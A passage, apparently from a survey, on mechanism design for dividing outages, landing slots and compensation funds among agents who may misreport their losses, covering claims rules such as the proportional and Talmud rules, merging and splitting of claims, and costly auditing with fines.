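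Their formula rewards some lies. Suppose the vehicles want to cross at seconds 20 and 24, and both could arrive much earlier. If both report honestly, they cross at 18 and 27. If the second vehicle reports 22 instead of 24, they cross at 17 and 26, so the second vehicle crosses one second closer to its ideal time. Under the uniform rule, by contrast, an agent with too large a share can't reduce it by changing its report.

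### A limited number of high claims

If the same group shares many outages, the operator can limit how often each agent claims a high loss. Suppose there will be ten outages, and a disconnected site loses 10 in a quiet hour and 40 in a busy one. Quiet and busy hours are equally likely, independently for each site and outage, and each agent knows in advance what its own site would lose in each outage. The operator requires each agent to label exactly five outages "high" and five "low". For each outage, it disconnects a site chosen at random from those whose agents labeled the outage "low", or from all three if every agent labeled it "high".

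If an agent has no idea which outages the others will label high, its site has a 7/12 chance of going dark in an outage the agent labels low and a 1/12 chance in one it labels high. Wherever the agent puts its labels, the site will go dark an average of 10/3 times, just as the agent couldn't change the site's chance of going dark in a single outage. But the agent can influence which outages affect its site. A high label lowers the site's chance of going dark in that outage by 1/2, which reduces the expected harm by 20 in a busy hour but only 5 in a quiet one, so the agent uses its high labels for busy hours first.

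An agent with exactly five busy hours can label every outage honestly. One with seven must label two busy hours low, and one with three must label two quiet hours high. On average, about 1.2 of an agent's ten labels are wrong. The table shows the expected harm to all three sites over the ten outages.

| Rule | Expected total harm |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 250 |
| Five high labels per agent | 165 |
| Operator knows every loss | 137.5 |

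The labels achieve about three quarters of the possible saving. With 100 outages and 50 high labels, they would achieve 92%, because the share of busy hours would usually be closer to half. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that the average shortfall per decision approaches zero as the number of linked decisions grows.

Other schemes give agents a budget of artificial currency to spend over time. Dai and colleagues note that these schemes have worked for allocating university courses and food-bank donations, although in theory they make honesty only an approximate equilibrium. Another approach uses each agent's reports to adjust what it can expect in later rounds, and can make honesty an exact equilibrium.

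Both approaches require the operator to know how often each agent's losses are high. If a site is busy for eight of the ten outages, five high labels are too few. But if the operator lets agents choose how many high labels they get, they will all ask for more. Dai and colleagues point out that past reports are also a poor guide, because agents may have distorted those too.

A budget also can't reveal differences between agents that never change. If A always loses 10, B always loses 20 and C always loses 40, no agent has a reason to label one outage high rather than another, and the result is no better than a lottery. Dai and colleagues give a similar example. A resource is always worth 1/3 to one agent and 2/3 to the other, but the planner doesn't know which is which. The agent with the lower value would never win if it were honest, so it copies the other's reports. Their mechanism uses occasional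 audits to handle such cases.

### Landing slots in bad weather

When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at a US airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. Until 1998, the FAA assigned these slots in order of estimated arrival time, using a procedure called Grover–Jack. Jensen (1999) explains in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* why this discouraged airlines from updating their estimates. If an airline reported that a mechanical fault would delay a flight, the flight moved down the queue and could then receive a weather delay as well. Airlines called this the double penalty, and the FAA acknowledged that airlines didn't send in information that would hurt them.

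The FAA also received cancellation notices sporadically and, on average, after the flight's scheduled departure, according to Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000) in *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*. A 1996 memo from the US Department of Transportation raised the concern that airlines might keep slots they didn't plan to use.

The FAA replaced Grover–Jack with *ration by schedule*, which assigns slots in the order of the published timetable. An airline no longer loses its place by reporting a delay, because the initial allocation doesn't depend on such reports. Airlines can then swap their own flights among their slots. A procedure called *Compression* then fills the vacant slots. It offers each one first to the owner's other flights and then to the earliest flight of any airline that can use it. The owner trades the slot it couldn't use for the later one that this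 flight gives up.

Jensen illustrates this with 11 flights from three airlines at an airport that can accept one every ten minutes. Ration by schedule causes 320 minutes of delay in total. Airline A cancels a flight and moves two others up, which reduces the total to 260 minutes but leaves A with an empty slot at 8:00, too early for its last flight, which can't arrive before 8:30. Compression moves the last four flights up by one slot each and saves another 40 minutes, of which A gets 10.

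The FAA began testing the new system at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. NEXTOR's *Collaborative Decision Making for Air Traffic Management* (1998) found that airlines now reported cancellations an average of 44 minutes before expected departure at San Francisco and 47 minutes before at Newark. It estimated that without the reform, the notices would have come 19 to 49 minutes after departure time at San Francisco and 29 to 64 minutes after at Newark. Compression reduced assigned ground delay by 13% at San Francisco and 12% at Newark, but airlines could have achieved slightly over half of that reduction by rearranging their own flights.

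These figures don't isolate the effect of better incentives. The reform also brought a new type of cancellation message, a shared data network and planning software, any of which could have led to earlier notices. Jensen had no reliable data from before 1998 and so couldn't compare delays before and after the reform.

Schummer and Vohra prove that an airline can't gain under Compression by misreporting when its flights could arrive. They count an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. However, an airline can sometimes gain by keeping a slot it can't use, for instance by filling it with a dummy flight.

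Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, design rules that give airlines a strong incentive to cancel flights promptly. Under these rules, a cancellation never makes any remaining flight land later, and no slot stays empty if a flight could move up into it. However, the rules don't make every trade that would benefit both airlines involved. Schummer and Abizada prove that any rule that did, while leaving no airline worse off than at the start, would give airlines a reason to misreport delays, a reason to misreport the cost of waiting, and a reason to put off cancelling. They see this as a partial justification for the FAA's practice of not asking airlines what a delay would cost them.

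## Sharing a shortfall among agents who state their own losses

The rules so far decide who will bear a harm before it happens. Often the harm has already happened, and the money available covers only part of it. Suppose an outage has damaged several sites and the operator has a limited compensation fund. Each site's agent claims an amount for its loss, the operator divides the fund according to these claims, and each site bears the rest of its loss. Economists call this a *claims problem*. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates its formal study to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill, although some of the rules are much older.

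### Four rules for dividing a fund

Suppose two agents claim 60 and 80 from a fund of 100, leaving a shortfall of 40. The *proportional* rule pays each claimant the same fraction of its claim, here 100/140. The *equal-awards* rule pays each claimant the same amount, except that none receives more than it claimed. The *equal-losses* rule leaves each claimant short by the same amount, except that no award falls below zero.

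The *contested-garment* rule divides only the contested amount equally between two claimants, a principle that Aumann and Maschler (1985) take from the Talmud. If one agent claims 60 of the 100 and the other claims 80, the first concedes 40 and the second concedes 20. They split the contested 40 equally, so the first receives 20 + 20 = 40 and the second receives 40 + 20 = 60.

| Rule | Award for claim of 60 | Award for claim of 80 | Uncovered losses |
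|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 42.9 | 57.1 | 17.1 and 22.9 |
| Equal awards | 50 | 50 | 10 and 30 |
| Equal losses | 40 | 60 | 20 and 20 |
| Contested garment | 40 | 60 | 20 and 20 |

With two claimants, the equal-losses and contested-garment rules agree if neither claim exceeds the fund. If the fund were 100 and the claims were 200 and 100, the equal-losses rule would give the larger claimant everything. The contested-garment rule would split the fund equally, because it ignores any part of a claim that exceeds the fund.

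The operator can also apply a rule to the shortfall instead of the fund. If it uses the equal-awards rule to divide the 40 of uncovered loss, each site bears 20, as it would if the operator applied the equal-losses rule to the fund. Thomson calls such a pair of rules *dual*. The proportional and contested-garment rules are their own duals, so each gives the same result whether the operator divides the money or the harm.

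### When claims are free

Under all four rules, an agent that raises its claim never receives less, and it often receives more. An agent whose site lost 60 can claim 80 and raise its award from 40 to 50 under the contested-garment rule, or from 42.9 to 50 under the proportional rule. It gains nothing from the same lie under the equal-awards rule, but an agent whose site lost 30 could claim 50 and receive 50.

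Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, study agents who can claim any amount without penalty, up to the same upper limit. They consider any rule that hands out the whole fund, gives equal claims equal awards, and never gives a larger claim a smaller award. In every equilibrium where agents don't randomize, all agents receive the same amount, whatever they really lost.

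To see why, suppose an agent receives less than an equal share. It can raise its claim to the limit, so that nobody claims more. It then receives at least as much as anyone else, and so at least an equal share. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody gets less than an equal share, so nobody can get more.

The result is less general if the only requirement on the rule is that an agent's award doesn't fall when its claim rises. Ashlagi and colleagues show that equal division still follows with two or three agents, but not always with more. It follows for any number of agents if the rule also prevents an agent from changing others' awards without changing its own.

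When claims are free, the operator therefore learns as little from them as it did from the three reports of 100 under the naive rule. If sites A, B and C lost 10, 20 and 40 and the fund holds 35, each receives 11.7. A profits by 1.7 from the outage, while 28.3 of C's loss remains uncovered.

### When claims cost something to support

Courts and insurers discourage inflated claims by asking for evidence and fining people who lie. But honest claimants also have to collect documents and pay lawyers. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) adds both costs to the claims problem. An agent pays a rate *p* for each unit it claims up to its true loss, and a rate *q*, which is at least *p*, for each unit above that. Its payoff is its award minus these costs. No agent may claim more than the fund, and the true losses add up to more than the fund.

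Whether honesty pays depends on the *slope* of the rule, meaning how much an agent's award rises per extra unit it claims. An agent that claims one unit less than its true loss saves *p* and gives up the slope. An agent that claims one unit more pays *q* and gains the slope. Honesty is therefore an agent's best choice in every claims problem exactly when

*p* ≤ the smallest slope and *q* ≥ the largest slope,

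where the smallest and largest are taken over all combinations of claims that exceed the fund. The condition also rules out large lies, because an agent that moves its claim further from the truth loses, or at best breaks even, on every unit along the way. As long as the fund falls short, honesty is then best whatever the others claim. If the fund could pay everyone in full, an extra unit claimed would bring in a full unit under any rule until the money ran out, and Zumer and colleagues leave that case aside.

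Under the proportional rule, an agent that claims c when the others claim S in total receives cE/(c + S) from a fund of E. The slope is

ES/(c + S)².

With a fund of 100, an agent that claims 100 against a single claim of 1 has a slope of about 0.01. An agent that claims 2 against others' claims totaling 99 has a slope of about 0.97. More extreme cases bring the slope arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The proportional rule can thus guarantee honesty only if proving a true loss is free and a false claim costs at least the amount falsely claimed.

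The equal-awards rule has the same problem, because its slope is 1 for a claim below the common amount and 0 for a claim above it. With three or more claimants, the equal-losses rule has a slope of 0 for any claim too small to earn an award, so it also needs free proof.

The contested-garment rule does better at encouraging honest reports. When neither claim exceeds the fund, it gives the first agent (E + c₁ − c₂)/2, so each extra unit the agent claims always raises its award by 1/2. Honesty is best whenever *p* is at most 1/2 and *q* is at least 1/2.

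### The widest range of costs

Zumer and colleagues prove limits that apply to every rule without jumps or too many kinks. Suppose N agents each claim the whole fund, E. Their awards average E/N, and an agent that claims nothing gets nothing, so the slopes of the awards between a claim of zero and a claim of E average 1/N across the agents. The smallest slope can't be above this average. Now suppose each agent claims only E/(N − 1), so that any N − 1 of the claims would use up the fund. The awards still average E/N, but the claims are smaller, so the slopes average (N − 1)/N. The largest slope can't be below that. A truthful rule therefore needs *p* to be at most 1/N and *q* to be at least 1 − 1/N.

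A rule called *TAL-1/N*, from a family of rules that generalize the Talmud's, reaches both limits. Each agent receives 1/N of its claim or its claim minus a common loss, whichever is larger. The operator sets the common loss so that the awards add up to the fund.

An agent that receives 1/N of its claim has a slope of 1/N. If an agent is instead one of k who bear the common loss, claiming one more unit increases the shortfall by one unit. The k agents share that increase equally, so the agent's award rises by 1 − 1/k. Apart from borderline cases, at least two agents share the loss this way, because no claim exceeds the fund. Every slope therefore lies between 1/N and 1 − 1/N.

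| Rule | Smallest slope | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 1 |
| Equal losses, three or more claimants | 0 | 1 − 1/N |
| TAL-1/N | 1/N | 1 − 1/N |

With two claimants, TAL-1/N is the contested-garment rule, and no other rule tolerates as wide a range of costs. With three or more claimants, Zumer and colleagues don't know whether a rule outside the Talmud family could match it.

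Suppose that honest proof costs 0.3 per unit and false claims cost 0.6, the fund is 100, and two sites have each lost 100. Under the proportional rule, when both claims are honest, an agent's payout changes by about 100 × 100/200² = 0.25 per unit claimed. Claiming one unit less therefore loses the agent about 0.25 but saves it 0.3, so both agents under-claim, and in equilibrium each claims 83.3. They still receive 50 each and spend less on proof. The drawback is that a site that lost only 85 would also claim 83.3 and receive as much as the site that lost 100.

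The proportional rule can also lead one agent to overstate its loss while the other understates its own. If the losses were 20 and 90, the slope would be 0.74 for the smaller claimant and 0.17 for the larger. If both claims started out honest, the smaller claimant would gain by inflating its claim and the larger by reducing it.

Under the contested-garment rule, the slope of 0.5 lies between the two costs, so an agent loses money by either understating or overstating its loss. An agent that claims 10 less than it lost gives up 5 and saves 3. If an agent's site lost 80 and it claims 90, it gains 5 and pays 6.

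These rates would fail if a third site joined, because *q* would then have to be at least 2/3. Suppose three sites have lost 50 each and the fund is still 100. An agent that overstates its loss by 3 under TAL-1/3 receives 2 more and pays 1.8. With ten claimants, *q* has to be at least 0.9 and *p* at most 0.1, so even the best rule allows little choice of rates in a large group.

The operator may not be able to choose the two costs separately, since stricter demands for evidence make honest claims more expensive too. If *p* is a fixed fraction of *q*, TAL-1/N can be truthful only when that fraction is at most 1/(N − 1), which is a half for three claimants and a ninth for ten. AI agents may make it harder to keep the fraction that low. If an agent can produce convincing invoices for almost nothing, fines will have to make up most of *q*, which requires the operator to catch enough of the lies.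 Zumer and colleagues take *q* as given and don't address which claims to audit.

Truthful reporting also costs the agents money. In the example with two losses of 100, the agents spend 60 on proof to share a fund of 100, so each ends up with 20. If claims were free and both agents claimed the maximum, each would keep 50. Zumer and colleagues prove that TAL-1/N leaves the claimants with the most money of any truthful rule they consider, because it works with the lowest *q* and so allows the lowest *p*. If *p* is half of *q*, the operator could lower *q* from 0.6 to 0.5, which would reduce *p* from 0.3 to 0.25 and save the two claimants 10. They would still do better with an equal split and no proof. Paying for proof is worthwhile only if it matters enough that larger losses receive more.

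The results also depend on costs rising linearly and on the cap on claims. A creditor may well be owed more than the whole fund, but under the contested-garment rule, the part of a claim above the fund does not increase the award, so an agent would have no reason to pay for proof of that part.

### Merging and splitting claims

So far, each agent has filed one claim, but two agents may pool their claims under one name, or one agent may file under several. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) describes a married couple who present themselves as a single creditor and a bank that divides its claim among its subsidiaries. Nobody has to misstate the total loss, so evidence about losses doesn't prevent either practice.

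Suppose the fund is 40 and the claims are 20, 20 and 40. The table shows the two small claimants' combined payout if they file separately or merge, and the large claimant's total payout if it files one claim or splits it into two claims of 20.

| Rule | Small claimants, separate | Small claimants, merged | Large claimant, one claim | Large claimant, two claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
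| Equal awards | 26.7 | 20 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Equal losses | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 | 20 |
| TAL-1/N | 13.3 | 20 | 26.7 | 20 |

Claimants gain by splitting under the equal-awards rule, because each extra name receives another equal share, and by merging under the equal-losses rule, because a merged claimant bears the common loss only once. TAL-1/3 gives the same awards as the equal-losses rule here, so the small claimants gain 6.7 by merging.

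The original Talmud rule, which uses a parameter of 1/2 for any number of claimants, rewards either splitting or merging claims, depending on the size of the fund. With claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and a fund of 400, de Frutos shows that the largest claimant raises its award from 125 to 175 by splitting its claim in half. With a fund of 700, the two smallest claimants raise their total from 166.7 to 200 by merging. According to Zumer and colleagues, any rule in the Talmud family with a fixed parameter θ resists merging when the fund is below a share θ of total claims, and resists splitting when it is above.

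Under TAL-1/N, the fund is never below 1/N of total claims, so splitting should be unprofitable. But an agent can exploit the fact that the parameter changes with the number of claimants. Suppose the fund is 100 and the claims are 100, 100 and 10. The awards are 48.3, 48.3 and 3.3. If one large claimant splits off a claim of 0.1 under a new name, N rises to four and the claimant of 10 gets a quarter of its claim instead of a third. The claimant with two names now receives 48.7 in total. With enough of these small claims, the claimant of 10 would get almost nothing. The invented names also raise the minimum *q* towards 1, so fines that used to deter false claims may no longer do so.

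The operator could prevent this by fixing the parameter in advance, say at 1/100. But with three or more claimants, honest proof could then cost at most 0.01 per unit.

### Why only the proportional rule resists both

O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only one that resists both merging and splitting, given some further conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims. de Frutos shows that the further conditions are unnecessary. The main steps are as follows:

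1. If a rule resists both, an agent's award can't depend on how the others divide their claims among themselves. When the others merge, their combined award stays the same, and so does what is left for the agent.
2. Such a rule must treat equal claims equally. Otherwise an agent could gain by filing under a more favoured name.
3. Suppose an agent's claim is a fraction s/t of the total. Split all the claims into t equal pieces. Each piece receives 1/t of the fund, so the agent's s pieces receive s/t of it, which is its proportional share.
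4. Any other claim lies between two such fractions that are as close together as one likes. Larger claims receive more under such a rule, so this claim's award must be proportional too.

Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, puts the proportional rule in the middle of a family that runs from equal awards to equal losses. Every rule in the family gives the same result whether the operator divides the fund at once or revises the awards as its size becomes clearer. Agents can't gain by merging their claims under the rules from equal awards to proportional, or by splitting them under the rules from proportional to equal losses. An operator that can verify who owns each claim needs to worry only about merging, so it can use any rule from equal awards to proportional.

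Cryptocurrency exchanges face the same choice when their software divides losses among trading accounts. If a losing trader's collateral runs out and the insurance fund can't cover the rest, the exchange forcibly reduces other traders' profitable positions, as Hyperliquid did on 10 October 2025. The exchange knows the size of each position, but a trader can choose how many accounts to hold it in. Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, prove for a broad class of rules that only proportional reductions resist both splitting and merging of accounts. Some exchanges also consider a trader's profit, which the trader can manipulate by closing a position and reopening it at once. This resets the recorded entry price without changing the position.

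*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) proposes reducing the accounts with the most debt relative to their capital until they meet a common ceiling on that ratio. Under this rule, a trader can't gain by splitting an account, and may lose if one of the new accounts has a higher ratio than the old one did. Traders therefore have a reason to pool their accounts. The rule leaves the exchange with the least risk, while proportional reductions spread the burden most evenly. Schlegel and Mamageishvili replayed the Hyperliquid episode across 18 markets and found that a range of rules between these two would have spread the burden more evenly and left less risk than the exchange's own method did.

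When agents state their own losses, no rule can guarantee honest claims and also resist both merging and splitting if honest proof costs anything. A rule that resists both has to be proportional, and the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if honest proof is free. TAL-1/N works best when proof is costly, but it rewards agents for pooling their claims and sometimes for inventing claimants.

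These guarantees cover the worst case, but the proportional rule may do well in a large group. Its slope equals the share of total claims that the fund covers, multiplied by the share of total claims made by the other agents. Suppose 100 agents have each lost 2 and the fund is 100. The slope is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5, so with the same costs of 0.3 and 0.6, each agent does best by reporting honestly if the others do. Under TAL-1/100 the slope would be 0.99, and every agent would inflate its claim. The proportional rule works here only because each claim is small and the fund covers about half of the total. If the fund covered a quarter of the losses, the slope would fall below 0.3 and the agents would under-claim.

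## Checking claims at a cost

The rules for sharing a fund keep claims truthful only if the penalty for a false claim is large enough. The penalty is usually a fine, and fines deter lying only if the operator catches enough false claims. Each check costs money, so the operator needs to know how few checks are enough and which reports to check.

### How often to check

Go back to the naive rule, under which the operator disconnects the site with the smallest stated loss. Site A's agent can avoid a loss of 10 by reporting 21. Suppose the operator checks the report of each site it is about to spare with probability p, and a check reveals the true loss. If the operator catches A's agent lying, A goes dark after all and pays a fine F. Lying then costs an average of p(10 + F), while honesty costs 10. Honesty is therefore the better choice if

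p(10 + F) ≥ 10.

With no fine, p has to be 1, because a liar that is caught only suffers the outage it would have had anyway. Even a small chance of not being caught makes the lie worth trying. If the fine is 90, p can be as low as 0.1.

The operator spares two sites in each outage, so it makes 2p checks on average. Honest reports reduce the expected damage from 23.3 to 10. With no fine, that saving covers the checks only if each costs less than 6.7. With a fine of 90, a check can cost up to 66.7.

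The operator doesn't know in advance that the liar is avoiding a loss of 10. With the same fine, deterring a site that would avoid a loss of 40 requires a checking probability of 40/130, or about 0.31. But since a check reveals the true loss, the operator can set the fine at nine times that loss, so that a probability of 0.1 is enough to deter every site.

Real penalties vary widely. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, while a driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. If the toll is $5 and the state charges the full fee, drivers gain nothing on average from evading it once the state catches one evader in 21.

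An operator should check slightly more often than the formula requires, because at exactly 0.1 A's agent is indifferent between honesty and lying. In an example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and an applicant caught falsely claiming the higher payment faces a penalty of 4. If the agency audits with probability p, an applicant who qualifies for 1 gets 1 by being honest and 2 − 4p by lying, so the two are equal when p is 1/4. At that probability, there is an equilibrium in which all these applicants lie, and the agency's payoff is 0.25. If the agency audits slightly more often, everyone is honest and its payoff is almost 1.875.

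### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose a check misses one lie in five and wrongly finds one honest report in 20 to be false. Without a fine, even constant checking now fails, because a liar escapes 20% of the time. With a fine, it is enough that

p × 0.8 × (10 + F) ≥ 10.

Honest sites now bear part of the burden. If a check wrongly finds site C's claim false, C suffers an outage with a harm of 40 and also pays the fine.

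| Fine | Chance of a check | Chance that C is wrongly punished | C's loss if that happens | C's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 3.1% | 50 | 1.56 |
| 90 | 0.125 | 0.6% | 130 | 0.81 |
| 990 | 0.0125 | 0.06% | 1,030 | 0.64 |

Larger fines reduce C's average loss, because fewer checks mean fewer mistaken outages. But they concentrate the loss in rare events that might bankrupt a small site. An agent with a faulty sensor faces a similar risk even if the check is perfect, because its figure is wrong and the operator can't tell that it reported in good faith. The operator could ignore small discrepancies, but agents would then exaggerate up to the permitted margin.

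### Checking only those who ask for relief

The economic theory of costly checks goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In its model, one party has an uncertain income that the other can learn only if someone pays for an audit. The two agree in advance when an audit will take place and how much the first party will pay.

Suppose a firm has borrowed money and only the firm knows its profits. Without an audit, it must pay the same amount whatever it reports, because otherwise it would report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. To pay less, it has to accept an audit, and it would ask for one only if the audit cost plus the reduced payment came to less than the fixed amount.

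Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind calls for audits only of low incomes. This looks like ordinary debt, where a firm either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. It also looks like insurance with a deductible, where people don't claim for small losses and the insurer investigates large ones. In a group that divides a harm, the operator could likewise assign each site a standard share and check only the sites that ask for relief.

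In this basic contract, the firm is always audited when it reports a low income. Townsend found that random audits can leave both parties better off, which fits the calculation for site A, where checking one claim in ten was enough with a fine in place.

### A favoured site and a threshold

Townsend's parties can pay each other, and in the basic model only one of them has private information. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies several informed agents who all want the same good, such as towns that each want a new hospital. The decision-maker can't use payments but can check an agent's report at a cost. An exemption from a harm is also a good. If one of two sites must take an outage, the operator has one exemption to give, and its value to the operator is the loss the exempt site avoids.

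The best rule for the operator is a *favoured-agent mechanism*. The operator picks one site to favour, sets a threshold, and then subtracts the cost of a check from each site's stated loss to get a net value.

- If every other site's net value is below the threshold, the favoured site gets the exemption and the operator checks nobody.
- If another site's net value is above the threshold, the operator checks the site with the highest net value, which may be the favoured one. That site gets the exemption if its report was true.

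No site can gain by lying. A site that isn't favoured can get the exemption only by passing a check. The favoured site gets it automatically when the others report low losses, whatever its own report. Otherwise, it has to pass a check too.

Suppose the two sites' losses are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. If the operator checked the higher report every time, the site with the lower loss would always go dark. The average loss would be 1/3, and the average total cost, including the check, would be 0.413.

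Some of these checks are wasteful, because when both losses are below 0.08, a check adds more to the total than it could save. The operator can instead spare site 1 whenever site 2 reports less than 0.08. This also avoids checking site 1 when only site 1's loss exceeds 0.08, since the operator spares site 1 whatever it reports. The total falls to 0.407.

The operator can do better still by raising the cut-off. If it spares site 1 without looking at its report, it avoids an average loss of E(t), where t is site 1's loss. If it compares the reports and checks the higher one, it avoids the larger of the two losses but pays for the check. Ben-Porath and colleagues define the cut-off t* as the loss at site 2 that makes these options equally good:

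E(t) = E(max{t, t*}) − c.

Here E(t) is 1/2. The larger of t and t* equals t* with probability t*, and otherwise it is t, so its average is

t*² + (1 − t*²)/2 = (1 + t*²)/2.

The condition becomes 1/2 = (1 + t*²)/2 − 0.08, which gives t*² = 0.16 and t* = 0.4. The net-value threshold is 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32. Site 2 therefore goes dark without a check if it reports less than 0.4, and the operator checks 60% of the time.

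| Rule for two sites | Average loss from the outage | Average cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher report | 0.333 | 0.080 | 0.413 |
| Favour site 1, cut-off 0.08 | 0.333 | 0.074 | 0.407 |
| Favour site 1, cut-off 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.048 | 0.392 |
| Operator knows both losses | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

The proof that no other rule does better starts from the same idea as the calculation for A. Let φ be the smallest chance of an exemption that a site can have by reporting honestly. No report may give the site more than a φ chance of an exemption without a check, or the site would make that report whenever honesty gave it only a φ chance. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, use this condition in a shorter proof that a threshold rule is best.

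A larger φ means the operator needs to check that site less often, but also forces the operator to spare the site more often when the site's loss is small. For a given threshold, both effects grow in proportion to φ. The operator therefore gains nothing by dividing the guarantee among several sites and can give all of it to the site where it helps most.

Erlanson and Kleiner also show that keeping reports secret doesn't help the operator in this model. For any Bayesian truthful rule, another rule has the same expected number of checks and gives each type the same chances, and under it honesty remains best even if agents know each other's reports. This equivalence does not hold when checks can be wrong.

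### Which site to favour

The operator should favour the site with the highest t* − c. For losses spread evenly from 0 to 1, t* − c equals √(2c) − c. If site 2 costs only 0.02 to check, its value is 0.18, compared with 0.32 for site 1, so the operator should favour site 1. Other things equal, the operator should favour a site that is harder to check, or whose losses are likely to be larger or are more predictable.

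This gives each site a reason to make itself hard to check, for example by keeping poor records. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that people may suspect the decision-maker of bias. A government that favours one town might face pressure from the others, so it may prefer to treat them all alike even though this costs more.

A fine reduces the number of checks here too. If the fine is f times what the exemption is worth to the agent, the operator can check with probability 1/(1 + f) instead of with certainty. When f is 9, the probability is again one in ten. The effective cost of a check falls from 0.08 to 0.008 and the cut-off falls from 0.4 to about 0.13, so the operator considers much smaller claims. Ben-Porath and his co-authors assume that the exemption is worth the same to every agent, but a fine of nine times the liar's true loss has the same effect without that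 assumption.

Some losses, such as the fear of residents in a care home, can't be checked at all. Ben-Porath and his co-authors show that the operator then has to ignore what the agent says about the uncheckable part and instead use the average value of that part, given the facts the operator can check. A care home whose residents are unusually frightened therefore gets no extra protection.

### One outage and many sites

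If one of three sites must lose power, the operator has two exemptions to give. The favoured-agent result applies directly only if the shortage is so severe that two of the three must lose power. *Optimal multi-unit allocation with costly verification* (Chua, Hu and Liu, 2023) studies how to allocate several identical goods and proposes a rule called the n-ascending mechanism.

In the two-site case, favouring site 1 makes site 2 the default bearer of the outage. Extending this idea to three sites gives a simpler rule. Site C is the default bearer and takes the outage without any checks unless it claims a loss above some cut-off. If it does, the operator assigns the outage to the site with the lowest reported loss, but checks the other two before sparing them. A and B can escape the outage only if C reports a low loss or they pass a check, so they gain nothing by lying, and neither does C.

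With the same evenly spread losses and a cost of 0.08 per check, the best cut-off s for this rule satisfies

s² − s³/3 = 0.16,

which gives about 0.43. The total cost is 0.365 on average, compared with 0.41 if the operator checks both spared sites every time and 0.5 for a lottery. The rule is truthful, though there may be a better one.

Checking doesn't scale well without fines, because the operator has to check every site it spares. With 13 sites, the 12 checks cost 0.96 in total. Even if the default bearer claims the maximum loss of 1, moving the outage costs more than it saves. The default bearer would therefore take the outage every time, however large its loss. A fine of nine times the true loss would cut the average cost of these checks to 0.096 and make claims worth considering again.

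### When the penalty is limited

An operator may discover a lie only after the outage, when the liar has already benefited from the exemption. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study this case in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*. In their model, the decision-maker later learns the winner's true type at no cost but can take back only part of the benefit, perhaps because a court might side with the winner.

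If the operator can take back 75% of what a liar gains from an exemption, the liar keeps a quarter. To keep sites honest, the rule must therefore make an honest site with a small loss at least a quarter as likely to be exempted as a site with a very large loss. A rule that always exempts the site with the highest report doesn't do this. Sites with the smallest losses would have almost no chance if they were honest, so they claim the maximum and accept the penalty. Sites with medium losses then have to do the same, and the exemption ends up being assigned by lottery.

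With few agents, the best rule sets a minimum and a maximum report. For two sites with evenly spread losses, these limits are 4/9 and 7/9. Sites with losses below 4/9 report 4/9, those with losses above 7/9 report 7/9, and the others report their true loss. The operator spares the site with the higher report and breaks ties at random. A site with a small loss has a 22% chance of being spared. Reporting 7/9 instead would raise that chance to 89%, but the site would expect to keep only a quarter of the benefit of being spared, so it would gain nothing. The average loss is 0.350, close to the 0.333 that an operator with full knowledge would achieve.

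With more agents, the best method is a shortlist and a lottery. Suppose the operator can spare only one of three sites. Each agent reports whether its site's loss is above 2/3. The operator shortlists every site whose agent says yes and gives each of the others a 7% chance of joining the list. It then spares one site at random from the shortlist, or from all three if the list is empty. A site with a loss above 2/3 has a 2/3 chance of being spared, and a site with a smaller loss has a 1/6 chance. An agent with a smaller loss could lie to raise its site's chance to 2/3, but it would keep only a quarter of the benefit. That is worth the same as a 1/6 chance of the full benefit, so the agent gains nothing on average by lying.

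Without the 7%, sites with smaller losses would lie. This rule spares an average loss of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a lottery and 3/4 if the operator knew every loss. Adding sites doesn't raise this average, because each low-loss site would have a smaller chance of being spared and the operator would have to reduce the chance for high-loss sites in the same proportion.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite a real case in which a vendor misrepresented what it had delivered. The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development reported, for October 2015 to March 2016, that the vendor had manipulated the contents of more than 55,000 food baskets for distribution in Syria. The vendor made about $106,000 from the fraud, or less than $2 a basket. One of the agency's partners noticed the discrepancies, and the vendor was barred from further work.

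Opening every basket to prevent a $2 fraud would probably have cost more than it saved, so the deterrent had to be the loss of future business. Because barring a vendor doesn't take back what it has already gained, a one-in-ten chance of detection would have deterred a vendor that cared only about money if its future contracts were worth more than ten times the gain, or about $1.06 million. This vendor either thought detection was less likely than that or had less future business to lose.

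### Auditors who start with little knowledge

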